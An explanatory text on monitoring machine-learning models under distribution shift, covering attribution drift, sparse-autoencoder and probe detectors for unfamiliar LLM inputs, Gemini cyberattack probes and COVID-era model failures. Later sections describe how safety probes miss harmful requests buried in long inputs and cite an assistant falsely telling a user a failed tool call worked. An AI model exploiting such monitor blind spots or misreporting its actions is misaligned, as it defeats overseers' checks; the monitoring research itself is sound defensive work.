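Mougan and colleagues instead train a classifier to distinguish attributions from the reference data from attributions from the new data, then test it on held-out examples. An AUC of 0.5 means no detectable difference. A higher AUC indicates that the two distributions of attributions differ, which they call explanation shift. The reference attributions must come from records that the original model was not trained on, or the classifier might detect overfitting instead of distribution shift.

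The classifier uses all of a record's attributions together, including their signs and sizes. If it is a logistic regression, its weights also show which features make the two periods distinguishable. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from Californian census data for 2014, then compared its attributions with those for several states in 2018. California in 2018 was the hardest to distinguish from the original data, and Puerto Rico was the easiest, mainly because of place of birth. For a different model, which predicted long commutes, Kansas was the easiest to distinguish. The same population can therefore differ greatly from the original data in one model's attributions but only slightly in another's.

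AWS and Google Cloud are winding down their commercial tools for monitoring attributions. AWS closed its monitoring service and Clarify, the service that calculates the attributions, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features, according to its notices *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* and *Clarify availability change*. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI, on which its attribution monitoring depends, on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Its list of discontinued services does not include the wider monitoring product, which also checks inputs. Both companies point customers to open-source software such as SHAP, so teams can still use the method but will have to run more of it themselves.

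### Models that retrain continuously

The models that choose advertisements at Meta learn continuously from users' clicks and other responses. They still need monitoring because continuous retraining can make a fault spread, as *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Suppose a corrupted feature makes the model overestimate the chance that people will click on an advertisement. The system shows the advertisements with the highest predictions, so more people see this one, and few of them click. The next version of the model trains on these results, so it learns from a different set of advertisements than it otherwise would have. Meta has hundreds of such models, each with thousands of features, and some use the outputs of others as inputs.

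Because clicks arrive quickly, engineers can tell that something is wrong by comparing the predicted number with the actual number. The difficulty is finding the feature responsible. They take a version of the model that has not trained on data from either the faulty period or the period before it, and replace each feature in turn with a fixed default value. Then they calculate:

importance of j = coverage of j × median size of j's effect where it has one

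The engineers rank the features by how much their importance has changed, and an expert investigates the top 30. They compare the faulty period with the same hour on the previous day, because comparing it with the preceding hour picked up ordinary daily cycles.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on 11 cases with 22 corrupted features in total. The top 30 included 15 of the 22, or 68 per cent, and at least one in every case. A simpler method, based on changes in each feature's correlation with the prediction, found 7 of the 20 corrupted features it could be tested on, or 35 per cent, and none in half of its cases.

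The attribution method mostly missed corrupted features that had previously mattered little when important features were corrupted at the same time. But it could find a minor feature that had suddenly become important. In one case, corruption made the values of two minor features about 30,000 times larger, and the method ranked them as the top two. The engineers then added a step to the model that limits the effect of such extreme values.

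These results came from cases where the engineers already knew something had failed. When they ran the method continuously as an alarm, few of its alerts came from corrupted features, because other changes in users and data also shift the attributions. They still found the continuous calculations useful for tracing faults after another alarm went off. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 1,000 features, comparing 10,000 examples from each period means running the model about 20 million times, whereas the correlation method needs only the logged data.

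### Attributions compared with inputs and predictions

A team could more easily monitor only the inputs or the predictions, so monitoring attributions is worthwhile only if it provides information that they don't. Mougan and colleagues tested this with two artificial inputs that each followed a bell curve with mean 0. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the product of the inputs, which were uncorrelated in the reference data but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data.

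They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each input between periods, with 50,000 samples from each period. The test gives a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The p-values for the inputs were 0.33 and 0.60, so there was no sign of a shift. For the attributions, both p-values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

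This is strong evidence against testing inputs one at a time, since neither input's own distribution had changed. It is only weak evidence against monitoring predictions, because the average product of the two inputs rises from 0 to 0.2, so a good model's predictions change as well. If absent features take values from the reference data independently, each input's Shapley value is half the prediction. A test of the predictions would have detected this shift about as easily as a test of the Shapley values.

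Mougan and colleagues made the comparison with predictions in further experiments. In one, they raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 towards 1 and recorded how closely each monitoring measure rose with it. In another, they trained an income model, without race as an input, on data from white Americans, then tested it on data with a growing share of Black Americans. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the size of the shift, where 1 means that they rose together in a straight line.

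| Monitoring measure | Changed correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of attributions (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Attributions had only a small advantage over predictions when the correlation changed, and no advantage over inputs when the new group appeared. Only the ranking, the measure Amazon chose, did badly in both experiments. A team monitoring both inputs and predictions would have noticed either shift without calculating attributions.

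None of these figures measures how well a method warns of lost accuracy. In a 2022 version of their work, Mougan and colleagues suggested that attributions could be a better indicator of declining performance than changes in inputs or predictions. By 2025, they stated that their method cannot predict such a decline. It is most useful for describing how a shift affects the model, which helps people decide where to look.

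### Linear models and changed correlations

Taly and Sato warn that monitoring each feature's attributions can miss a changed correlation if the model is linear. Mougan and colleagues also analyse a linear model but conclude that attributions do reveal the change. Both conclusions are correct because the two groups treat absent features differently.

Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and the same spread, and we want to explain its output for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. With independent filling-in, the attributions are 2 and 0 however correlated the inputs are, because each attribution depends only on its own input. So if each input's distribution stays the same, its attributions don't change, even if the correlation does.

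Mougan and colleagues' proof uses conditional filling-in, which estimates an absent feature from those present. Suppose the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. Learning that x₁ is 2 now raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to 1, so the expected output with x₁ alone is 3. Learning that x₂ is 0 leaves the expected output at 0. The Shapley values are:

φ₁ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

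Before the change, the attributions were 2 and 0, so they have drifted even though the example and the model are the same. They drift only if the software estimates the new correlation from the new data. If it keeps using the old correlation of 0, the attributions remain 2 and 0.

A suitable classifier can also detect the change with independent filling-in, because the two attributions now rise and fall together. Logistic regression is unsuitable because it detects differences in a weighted sum of the attributions, and their averages have not changed.

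On four prediction tasks with census data, Mougan and colleagues found that the choice between the two kinds of attribution made almost no difference. For income, the classifier's AUC was 0.736 with either kind. But they used linear models for both the predictions and the classifier. Each kind of attribution is then a weighted sum of the inputs, and a linear classifier can usually extract the same information from both.

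Detecting a changed correlation is not always helpful. If the hotel's guests began to skip breakfast, model A's attributions would drift under conditional filling-in, even though model A does not rely on breakfasts and would still predict the right tax.

### Failures without attribution drift

Taly and Sato give an example in which a model fails completely without any attribution drift. The right answer is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, but the model returns x₁. It is always right in the first period, when x₂ is always 0, and always wrong once x₂ changes to 1 in the second. The attributions don't drift because the model ignores x₂, and x₁ is 0 and 1 equally often in both periods.

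| Period | x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When x₂ moves from 0 to 1, accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 0. The attribution of x₂ is zero in both periods because the model does not use it. The attributions of x₁ don't change either, because x₁ is 1 half the time in both periods. The predictions also have the same distribution as before. In practice, x₂ might record whether a sensor is wired backwards, which would reverse the meaning of its reading, x₁.

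Monitoring the inputs would expose this shift at once, but ignoring unused features is supposed to be an advantage of attributions. In another test, Mougan and colleagues shifted an input that was irrelevant to the right answer. The input test detected a change, while the attributions and predictions correctly stayed the same. An attribution of zero means that the model ignores a feature, either because the feature doesn't matter or because the training data contained no evidence that it does. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which unused inputs to keep monitoring.

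In a pure concept shift, monitoring the inputs doesn't help either, since only the right answers change. Attributions become useful again once some new labels arrive, because the team can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with those of the first. Mougan and colleagues did this with two artificial tasks, where the answers were x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂². The inputs, answers and predictions had the same distributions in both tasks, but the attributions differed.

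Attributions can also miss some failures that affect the features a model uses. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to 20 artificial features and tested a random forest that had been trained on clean data. Its AUC fell from about 0.94 to 0.85, but the five features with the largest average SHAP values stayed the same, in the same order, and only one of the top ten changed. Zafar and colleagues compared the top features and their order, not the sizes of their attributions, so Google's measure or a classifier might have done better.

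An average over everyone can hide harm to one group. Zafar and colleagues also trained a random forest on the records used to study COMPAS, the re-arrest tool, and added noise to age and race. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points. But the false positive rate, the share of people not re-arrested whom the model wrongly flagged, rose from 38 to 70 per cent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so someone monitoring only those five would have missed its drift.

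### Alarms without failures

The XOR model can also produce a false alarm. If every new case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the mean attribution of x₁ (with a baseline of 0) doubles from 0.5 to 1. This change in the mix of cases affects the model's outputs, but they are all still correct.

Changes in several attributions can also cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, both sets of attributions change, but the predictions keep the same distribution and accuracy. Mougan and colleagues count detecting this change as an advantage over monitoring predictions. It does help someone who wants to know how the model is working, but it is a false alarm for someone deciding whether to withdraw the model.

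One way to try to catch more failures is to combine several monitors. Zafar and colleagues' system raises an alarm if the top attributions change, if a detector finds a shift in the inputs, or if the model's confidence suggests that its accuracy has fallen. It raised an alarm in all 22 of their tests. These included a credit model whose AUC was 0.757 both before and after they added noise, and a model of household spending whose AUC fell only from 0.870 to 0.8699. All 22 tests used shifted data, so they don't measure how often the system raises an alarm when there is no shift. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and of people learning to ignore them.

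When a combined system raises an alarm, a sensible response is to label a small sample of new cases. If 200 new labels show that accuracy has held up, the team can keep the model running and update its reference data. When labels are slow to arrive, the people reviewing the alarm have to decide based on the cause they find.

### How early the warning comes

An alarm is most useful if it sounds before the model fails. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests whether attributions change early enough to give that warning. The models in the study classify graphs, which are networks of points joined by links, such as accounts linked by payments. The attributions measure how much each link matters to the model.

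A model may have two ways to recognise the same thing. Suppose it can identify a fraud ring from either of two patterns of payments. If one pattern gradually disappears, the model can rely on the other and still be right. The attributions change at this point, but accuracy falls only when the second pattern disappears too, so the change in attributions gives early warning.

Szandala and Raczkowski had each model return a set of possible answers, chosen to contain the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. They counted a model as failing when its sets contained the right answer less often than that. They wrote down their predictions for six kinds of change before testing them on artificial graphs, with 30 runs of each.

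Their main measure tracked how much importance had been lost by the links that mattered in the reference period. In three kinds of gradual change, it typically gave 8 to 13 steps of warning, where each step was a new batch of 64 graphs. In a fourth kind, it raised the alarm 14 steps too late because new links had taken over the importance of the old ones. They then added a measure of how importance was distributed among the different kinds of link, and the two measures together gave 8 to 14.5 steps of warning for all four. They designed this repair after seeing the failure, so its success is weaker evidence than the predictions that held.

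There was no warning when both patterns collapsed suddenly, as Szandala and Raczkowski had predicted. The main measure also raised no alarm in any of the 30 runs of a harmless change. In a separate test, Szandala and Raczkowski increased the number of background links. The models failed in every run, but the main measure never raised an alarm, while the added measure raised one in 29 of the 30 runs.

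The warning depended on the model having a second pattern to fall back on. Szandala and Raczkowski removed the first pattern from the reference graphs and measured each model's accuracy. Eighteen of the 30 models stayed at least 96 per cent accurate, and when the first pattern's points disappeared from the network, the alarm typically came 29 steps before these models failed. For the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps after the failure, across the three gradual changes that the main measure could detect. A team can run this check before release, but the team needs labels and has to guess which pattern will disappear.

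Monitoring the inputs often gave an earlier warning than monitoring attributions. Szandala and Raczkowski adjusted each monitor so that it caused no false alarms in the harmless test. Across the different changes, a simple comparison of how many links each point had typically gave 8 steps of warning, compared with 3 for the main attribution measure. The link comparison also detected the increase in background links. Attributions caused fewer false alarms in a test with real Bitcoin transactions, where each monitor used its default threshold. In 15 runs without drift, the main attribution measure raised no alarms, while the two input monitors raised alarms in 2 and 3 runs.

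In the same Bitcoin data, Szandala and Raczkowski created a gradual change in two stages. They removed well-connected points from the networks, then made illegal transactions look like legal ones. The main attribution measure raised the alarm in all 15 runs, typically 27 steps before the model began to fail. The length of this warning partly depends on the schedule they chose, because the alarm responded to the missing points and the harm came later from the disguised transactions. Without the disguised transactions, the same alarm might have been false.

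The Bitcoin data also contain a real shock, the shutdown of a darknet market. The model became much worse at recognising illegal transactions, but none of the monitors that didn't use labels raised an alarm in any of the 15 runs. The shutdown was abrupt, so there was no period when the model's reliance had changed but its predictions were still right. The new illegal transactions also looked different from the old ones, and the model missed them without any change in reliance that the monitors could detect.

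## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a language model's internal activity

A company that runs a chatbot can look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data, by checking whether the model's internal activity is unusual while it processes a prompt. A bank can compare this week's card payments directly with its fraud model's training data, but the chatbot company can't easily do the same with prompts, because they have no fixed columns and the training text includes a large part of the internet.

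### What "unfamiliar" means for a model trained on the internet

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are hard to test because a test needs inputs that are known to be unfamiliar. Even an odd-looking prompt, such as a question about medieval tax law with three spelling mistakes, may well resemble something in the training text. Nobody can quickly search trillions of words for everything that resembles a prompt, and it isn't clear what should count as resemblance, since a prompt can have familiar words and an unfamiliar subject, or the reverse.

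*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines an input as out-of-distribution if it differs from a reference set for the deployment, whether or not the model's original training data included anything similar. A company with a tax chatbot could use ordinary tax questions as the reference set. A request for a soup recipe would then be out-of-distribution, even though the model can probably answer it well.

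Another approach is to restrict what the monitor learns from. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own monitors on a narrow set of conversations that left out certain kinds of bad behaviour. For example, every call to an outside tool succeeded in the training conversations, but in one test a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked.

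In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typing errors, so any error is new to the model. The researchers then added one error each to a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changing the capitals.

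These errors never changed the length of a text, and the model processed text one character at a time. A model that uses larger tokens would split a misspelled word into different pieces, and that alone might change its activity.

Suresh and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the clean stories. These autoencoders rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few internal features. When every word was misspelled, the text activated nearly 30 per cent more features in layer 6 than the clean version did. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. The researchers call the extra features spurious because the model activates them for things the original story doesn't contain.

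### The energy score

Counting features ignores how rare each one is, and also ignores whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Suresh and colleagues therefore combine both in what they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is the network's activity at one token and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. In the second term, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active at all. The logarithm is larger for rarer features, so a rare feature adds more to the score than a common one of the same strength.

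In an invented example, s is 4 and the autoencoder has three features.

| Feature | Share of training examples | Logarithm | Strength, familiar input | Strength, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.60 | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose the reconstruction error is 4 for the familiar input and 10 for the unfamiliar one. The scores are:

familiar: 4/4 + 2 × 1.39 + 1 × 2.20 ≈ 6.0

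unfamiliar: 10/4 + 2 × 1.39 + 1 × 2.20 + 1.5 × 4.60 ≈ 14.4

Most of the difference comes from feature 3, which was active in only 1 per cent of the training examples.

Real differences are much smaller. The mean score was 527.9 for clean children's stories and 568.7 for the same stories with half the words misspelled. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so by this measure Shakespeare is less familiar to the model than the misspelled stories.

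A score is therefore useful only when compared with the usual range for familiar text. When 80 per cent of words contained errors, a cut-off two standard deviations above the clean average correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the misspelled texts and 97.7 per cent of the clean ones. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would get 23,000 false alarms daily. When only 20 per cent of words contained errors, many of the scores overlapped with those of clean text.

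They overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. Errors in 80 per cent of the words raised its mean score on the stories from 771.8 to 858.9. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama's larger and more varied training data made typing errors less unusual for it.

### Typing errors and wrong answers

To test whether unfamiliar text also causes mistakes, Suresh and colleagues added errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They left the digits alone because changing a number could make a question impossible to answer.

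| Model | Correct, no errors | Correct, errors in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Five per cent of a 40-word question is two words. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost 5 points even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the error. All three are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the drop may well differ for current models.

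Some of the drop may come from memorisation. MMLU has been public for years, and a model that has memorised a question could fail to recall the answer when the wording changes. The researchers repeated the test on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that appear in training data. Errors in 75 per cent of words reduced Llama's accuracy on this version from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent, about half the drop that errors in 5 per cent of words caused on the original exam.

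The number of active features in Llama rose along with the errors, by up to 10 per cent on the second exam. This is weaker evidence than the small model's result. Llama uses larger tokens, so some of the rise may come from how it splits misspelled words. Some of the extra features may also correctly represent a spelling mistake.

### Predicting individual errors

An operator needs to know which answers to distrust, and may be unable to identify them from unfamiliarity scores even when average scores and error rates rise together. Suppose typing errors raise every question's score by a tenth and cause 15 more wrong answers in every hundred. A graph of the averages will look convincing even if those 15 errors have nothing to do with which questions score highest.

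Suresh and colleagues did not test whether the highest-scoring questions were the ones the models got wrong. In their closest experiment, they trained the small model further on misspelled stories. Training on stories with high scores reduced its loss about 3 per cent more than training on those with the lowest. The score therefore identifies text from which the model has more to learn, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a high score predicts a wrong answer.

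A change in active features can also be harmless. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small edits to a request's punctuation or wording with changes to its surroundings, such as an irrelevant sentence or a different format. In all 27 sparse autoencoders they used, from eight language models, changing the surroundings had a larger consistent effect on the features than editing the request. A detector that responds to any change in features could therefore raise an alarm when a user pastes a question into a form.

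Mei and Ma predicted a classifier's errors more accurately by accounting for the features it relies on. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using autoencoder features, then reworded the prompts. They multiplied the change in each selected feature by the classifier's weight for that feature. Adding this information to the classifier's original margin, the distance of its score from the cut-off, improved the prediction of which prompts it would repeatedly get wrong. The AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.935 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.901 to 0.958 for Llama. These results concern the classifier's errors, not wrong answers from the language models.

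Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, predicted wrong answers. Each of their prompts pairs eight nouns with eight actions, adds random filler, and ends with a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. A probe predicts the right action from the model's internal activity, and the model's answer is suspect if it differs from the probe's. Across 16 models, this disagreement predicted errors better than the model's own confidence, with an AUC 0.079 higher.

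The probe wasn't clearly better than entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and needs no probe. Its advantage over entropy was 0.025, with a margin of error that included zero. The probe kept its advantage over confidence in all six models when tested with unfamiliar words, different filler text or a different amount of filler, and in five when two of these changes were combined. The task is artificial and has one-word answers, so it's hard to say how much of this would carry over to a long answer about tax.

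### Perplexity and distance

A detector that needs a sparse autoencoder should do better than simpler ones to justify the trouble. One simple measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the activity is from its average on reference data:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average activity, and Σ describes how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. If one number usually varies by 10 and another by 1, and they vary independently, a difference of 5 from the average counts as 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second.

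Suresh and colleagues compared their energy score with this distance and with the entropy of the model's output. The table shows the AUC for telling misspelled stories from clean ones.

| Measure | Errors in 20% of words | Errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score was best, but the distance was close. The comparison leaves out perplexity, which is the most obvious rival. Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the text itself:

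perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A misspelled word contains improbable characters, so perplexity might detect typing errors very well, without anyone looking inside the model.

*AP-OOD* (2026) tested a small language model, Pythia-160M, on five kinds of unfamiliar text. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance, the simplest method based on the model's internal activity. A new method that learns how to combine the activity at different tokens did better than both, with an AUC of 0.867.

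On posts from the message board 4chan, the distance had an AUC of 0.353. Guessing would give 0.5, so the distance usually ranked the posts as more familiar than the reference text. Saghir found similar reversals in other data and explains how they happen. For example, familiar inputs might have values of −4 and 4, averaging 0, while unfamiliar ones have values of 1 and 3, averaging 2. The two groups have different averages, but both unfamiliar inputs are closer to 0 than either familiar one. A detector that uses distance from 0 to measure unfamiliarity would therefore rank the unfamiliar inputs as more familiar.

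In Saghir's test with hateful tweets, a distance score had an AUC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same measurements, so they contained useful information that the distance score used incorrectly. Saghir also found that some detectors mostly respond to length. One detector's AUC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the spam and the ordinary messages had similar lengths. Length can't explain the results from the children's stories, because the typing errors didn't change the stories' length.

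Detectors of unfamiliar text can improve a monitor that looks for bad behaviour directly. Feng and colleagues' monitor caught 39 per cent of failures of kinds missing from its training data. Adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45 per cent, a larger gain than using a monitor with 20 times as many parameters. Because unfamiliar text can be harmless, they also measured false alarms on ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding harmless cases like these to the training data when they turn up.

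### Unfamiliar images

The problem is easier for an image classifier with a known training set. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers and recorded the average features for each class. If the classifier labels a new image "crow", their method compares its features with the average for crows:

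similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ × ‖μ‖)

Here z is the list of the image's feature strengths and μ is the average list for the predicted class. The method averages the similarity over the layers, and a low result means the image is probably unfamiliar.

Unlike the energy score, this method relies on which features are active. These autoencoders always keep a fixed number of features active, so an unfamiliar image can't activate more of them. The method also needs a predicted class to compare with, which a chatbot's answer doesn't have.

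Across eight sets of unfamiliar images, the method's average AUC with a vision transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, it led by only 0.896 to 0.893. The transformer version scored 0.986 on handwritten digits but 0.726 on the hardest set of photographs.

Detection worked better with several layers than with the last one alone. Blurred or otherwise damaged photographs stood out more in earlier layers, and by the last layer they looked much like normal ones. This may be because a good classifier learns to ignore damage that doesn't change the answer. If so, a detector that uses early layers may flag images that the network classifies correctly.

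### When the detector meets unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift can also break a detector, because the detector is itself fitted to examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the less statements resembled a model's training text, as measured by perplexity, the harder it was to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. A probe for false statements might therefore work worst on unfamiliar wording, which is where people most want to use it.

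*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with input length at Google DeepMind. The team wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long inputs takes a lot of computing resources, so they trained most of their probes on short ones. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly harmless code with a harmful request somewhere in it.

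The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them:

score = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. On its own, the request averages 5. With 900 tokens of harmless code around it, the average is (500 − 900)/1,000 = −0.4, and the probe misses it. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for an input with no harmful request.

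Taking the highest token score solves this, because it stays at 5 however much code surrounds the request. But a longer input has more tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million does so, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent for an input of 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe is a compromise. It calculates an average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. In the example, a stray token scoring 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4 and no alarm, while ten tokens from the request still average 5. (The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token.)

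| Method | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the input | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

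The averaging probe would have looked reasonably good if tested only on short inputs. Training on long inputs also fixed the problem with length, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Taking a maximum can cause far more false alarms than the table shows, and another version of that probe flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long inputs. The chosen probe handled long inputs but still missed 26 per cent of harmful conversations whose purpose became clear only over several turns.

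Running a probe costs almost nothing, so Kramár and colleagues also tested using one to decide when to run a larger model. Their system treats inputs that score below a lower cut-off as harmless and those above a higher cut-off as harmful, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 per cent of inputs to Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input still did better than Flash alone.

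This helps only if the probe's score is near the cut-offs when the probe is wrong. The averaging probe in the example scores the long harmful input at −1, the same as pure code, so the larger model would never receive it.

### Probes that transfer better

One reason probes fail on data unlike their training data is that they learn shortcuts. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, a probe trained to recognise correct answers may measure only length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) remove this kind of shortcut by changing what the probe has to predict. They add the word "True" or "False" after an answer, and the probe has to predict whether that word is right. They use each word equally often after correct answers, and do the same for wrong answers, so the length of the answer doesn't predict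 the label.

The table shows the AUC for Gemma 2 2B, using probes trained on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested on two others.

| Test questions | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better on the questions it was trained for and clearly worse on the others. Across three models, the probe trained on balanced labels did better in five of the six tests on new questions. The two kinds of probe also used activity from different places in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The AUCs on new questions were between 0.57 and 0.74, which is too low to trust the probe's result for a single answer.

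Training probes on harder questions may also help. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that probes for detecting correct code stayed well above chance on other benchmarks, and that probes trained on complex problems transferred well to easier ones.

Changing the model is another kind of shift, because a new model encodes the same input differently in its internal activity. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activity and the activity for several hundred fixed examples. Any model can process the same examples, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing. They also transferred to related datasets without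 labelled examples from them. But transfer could still fail, and on one set of questions about common misconceptions the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, got better results across models by rotating one model's activity to match another's, using 600 ordinary sentences. The simplest probes transferred best. They use the difference between the average activity for the two classes and have no settings to tune. On the misconception questions, replacing a more closely fitted probe with this one lowered the AUC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. In contrast, Bhandari and colleagues found that their more complex probes beat the simple ones in five of six tests on new questions. The results may differ because Bhandari and colleagues changed the questions and kept the same model.

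Long inputs remained a problem. Alpman and Altun trained probes on short texts to detect instructions planted in a prompt, then tested them on documents of 4,000 tokens. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.76 for probes transferred between models and 0.77 for probes trained on the same model, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.84. The probes read the activity at the last token, so averaging can't have diluted the signal. Alpman and Altun have not established why the probes did poorly.

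## Responding when the world changes abruptly: online purchasing in 2020

In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought, how quickly goods reached them and what shops had in stock. Models that companies had relied on for years began to make many more mistakes. The people in charge of these models had to decide how to respond without knowing how long the new conditions would last.

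### Shopping, stock and fraud models in spring 2020

*Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Heaven, 2020) reports that products related to COVID-19 filled Amazon's ten most common searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February, displacing phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. The searches peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. By the week of 12 to 18 April, the top ten searches on Amazon.com were all for toilet paper, paper towels, hand sanitiser, masks or disinfectants. People were also buying in bulk, and most of those who looked for masks bought a pack of 50.

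Models that manage stock had trouble when online orders changed abruptly in 2020. A company that supplies sauces to retailers in India needed help when bulk orders no longer matched its forecasts. In April, The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains* (2020) described similar trouble at Walmart, whose software predicts how many nappies and garden hoses its shops need.

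The clearest figures come from Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from shops and deliver them. One of its models predicts whether an item will be on the shelf when the shopper arrives. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, from mid-March, the company's measure of the model's performance fell from 93 to 61 per cent. By June, after engineers had overhauled the model, the measure had recovered to only about 85 per cent.

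Accounts differ on how well fraud detection worked. David Excell, the founder of the fraud-detection company Featurespace, told Heaven that its system had not suffered much. People kept shopping at Amazon and paying for Netflix, but they made fewer expensive purchases and visited fewer new places, and expensive purchases and new places tend to look suspicious. Engineers had to step in only when many customers bought garden equipment and power tools. Featurespace sells the system, though, and Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’* describes financial firms' detection systems as swamped with false positives.

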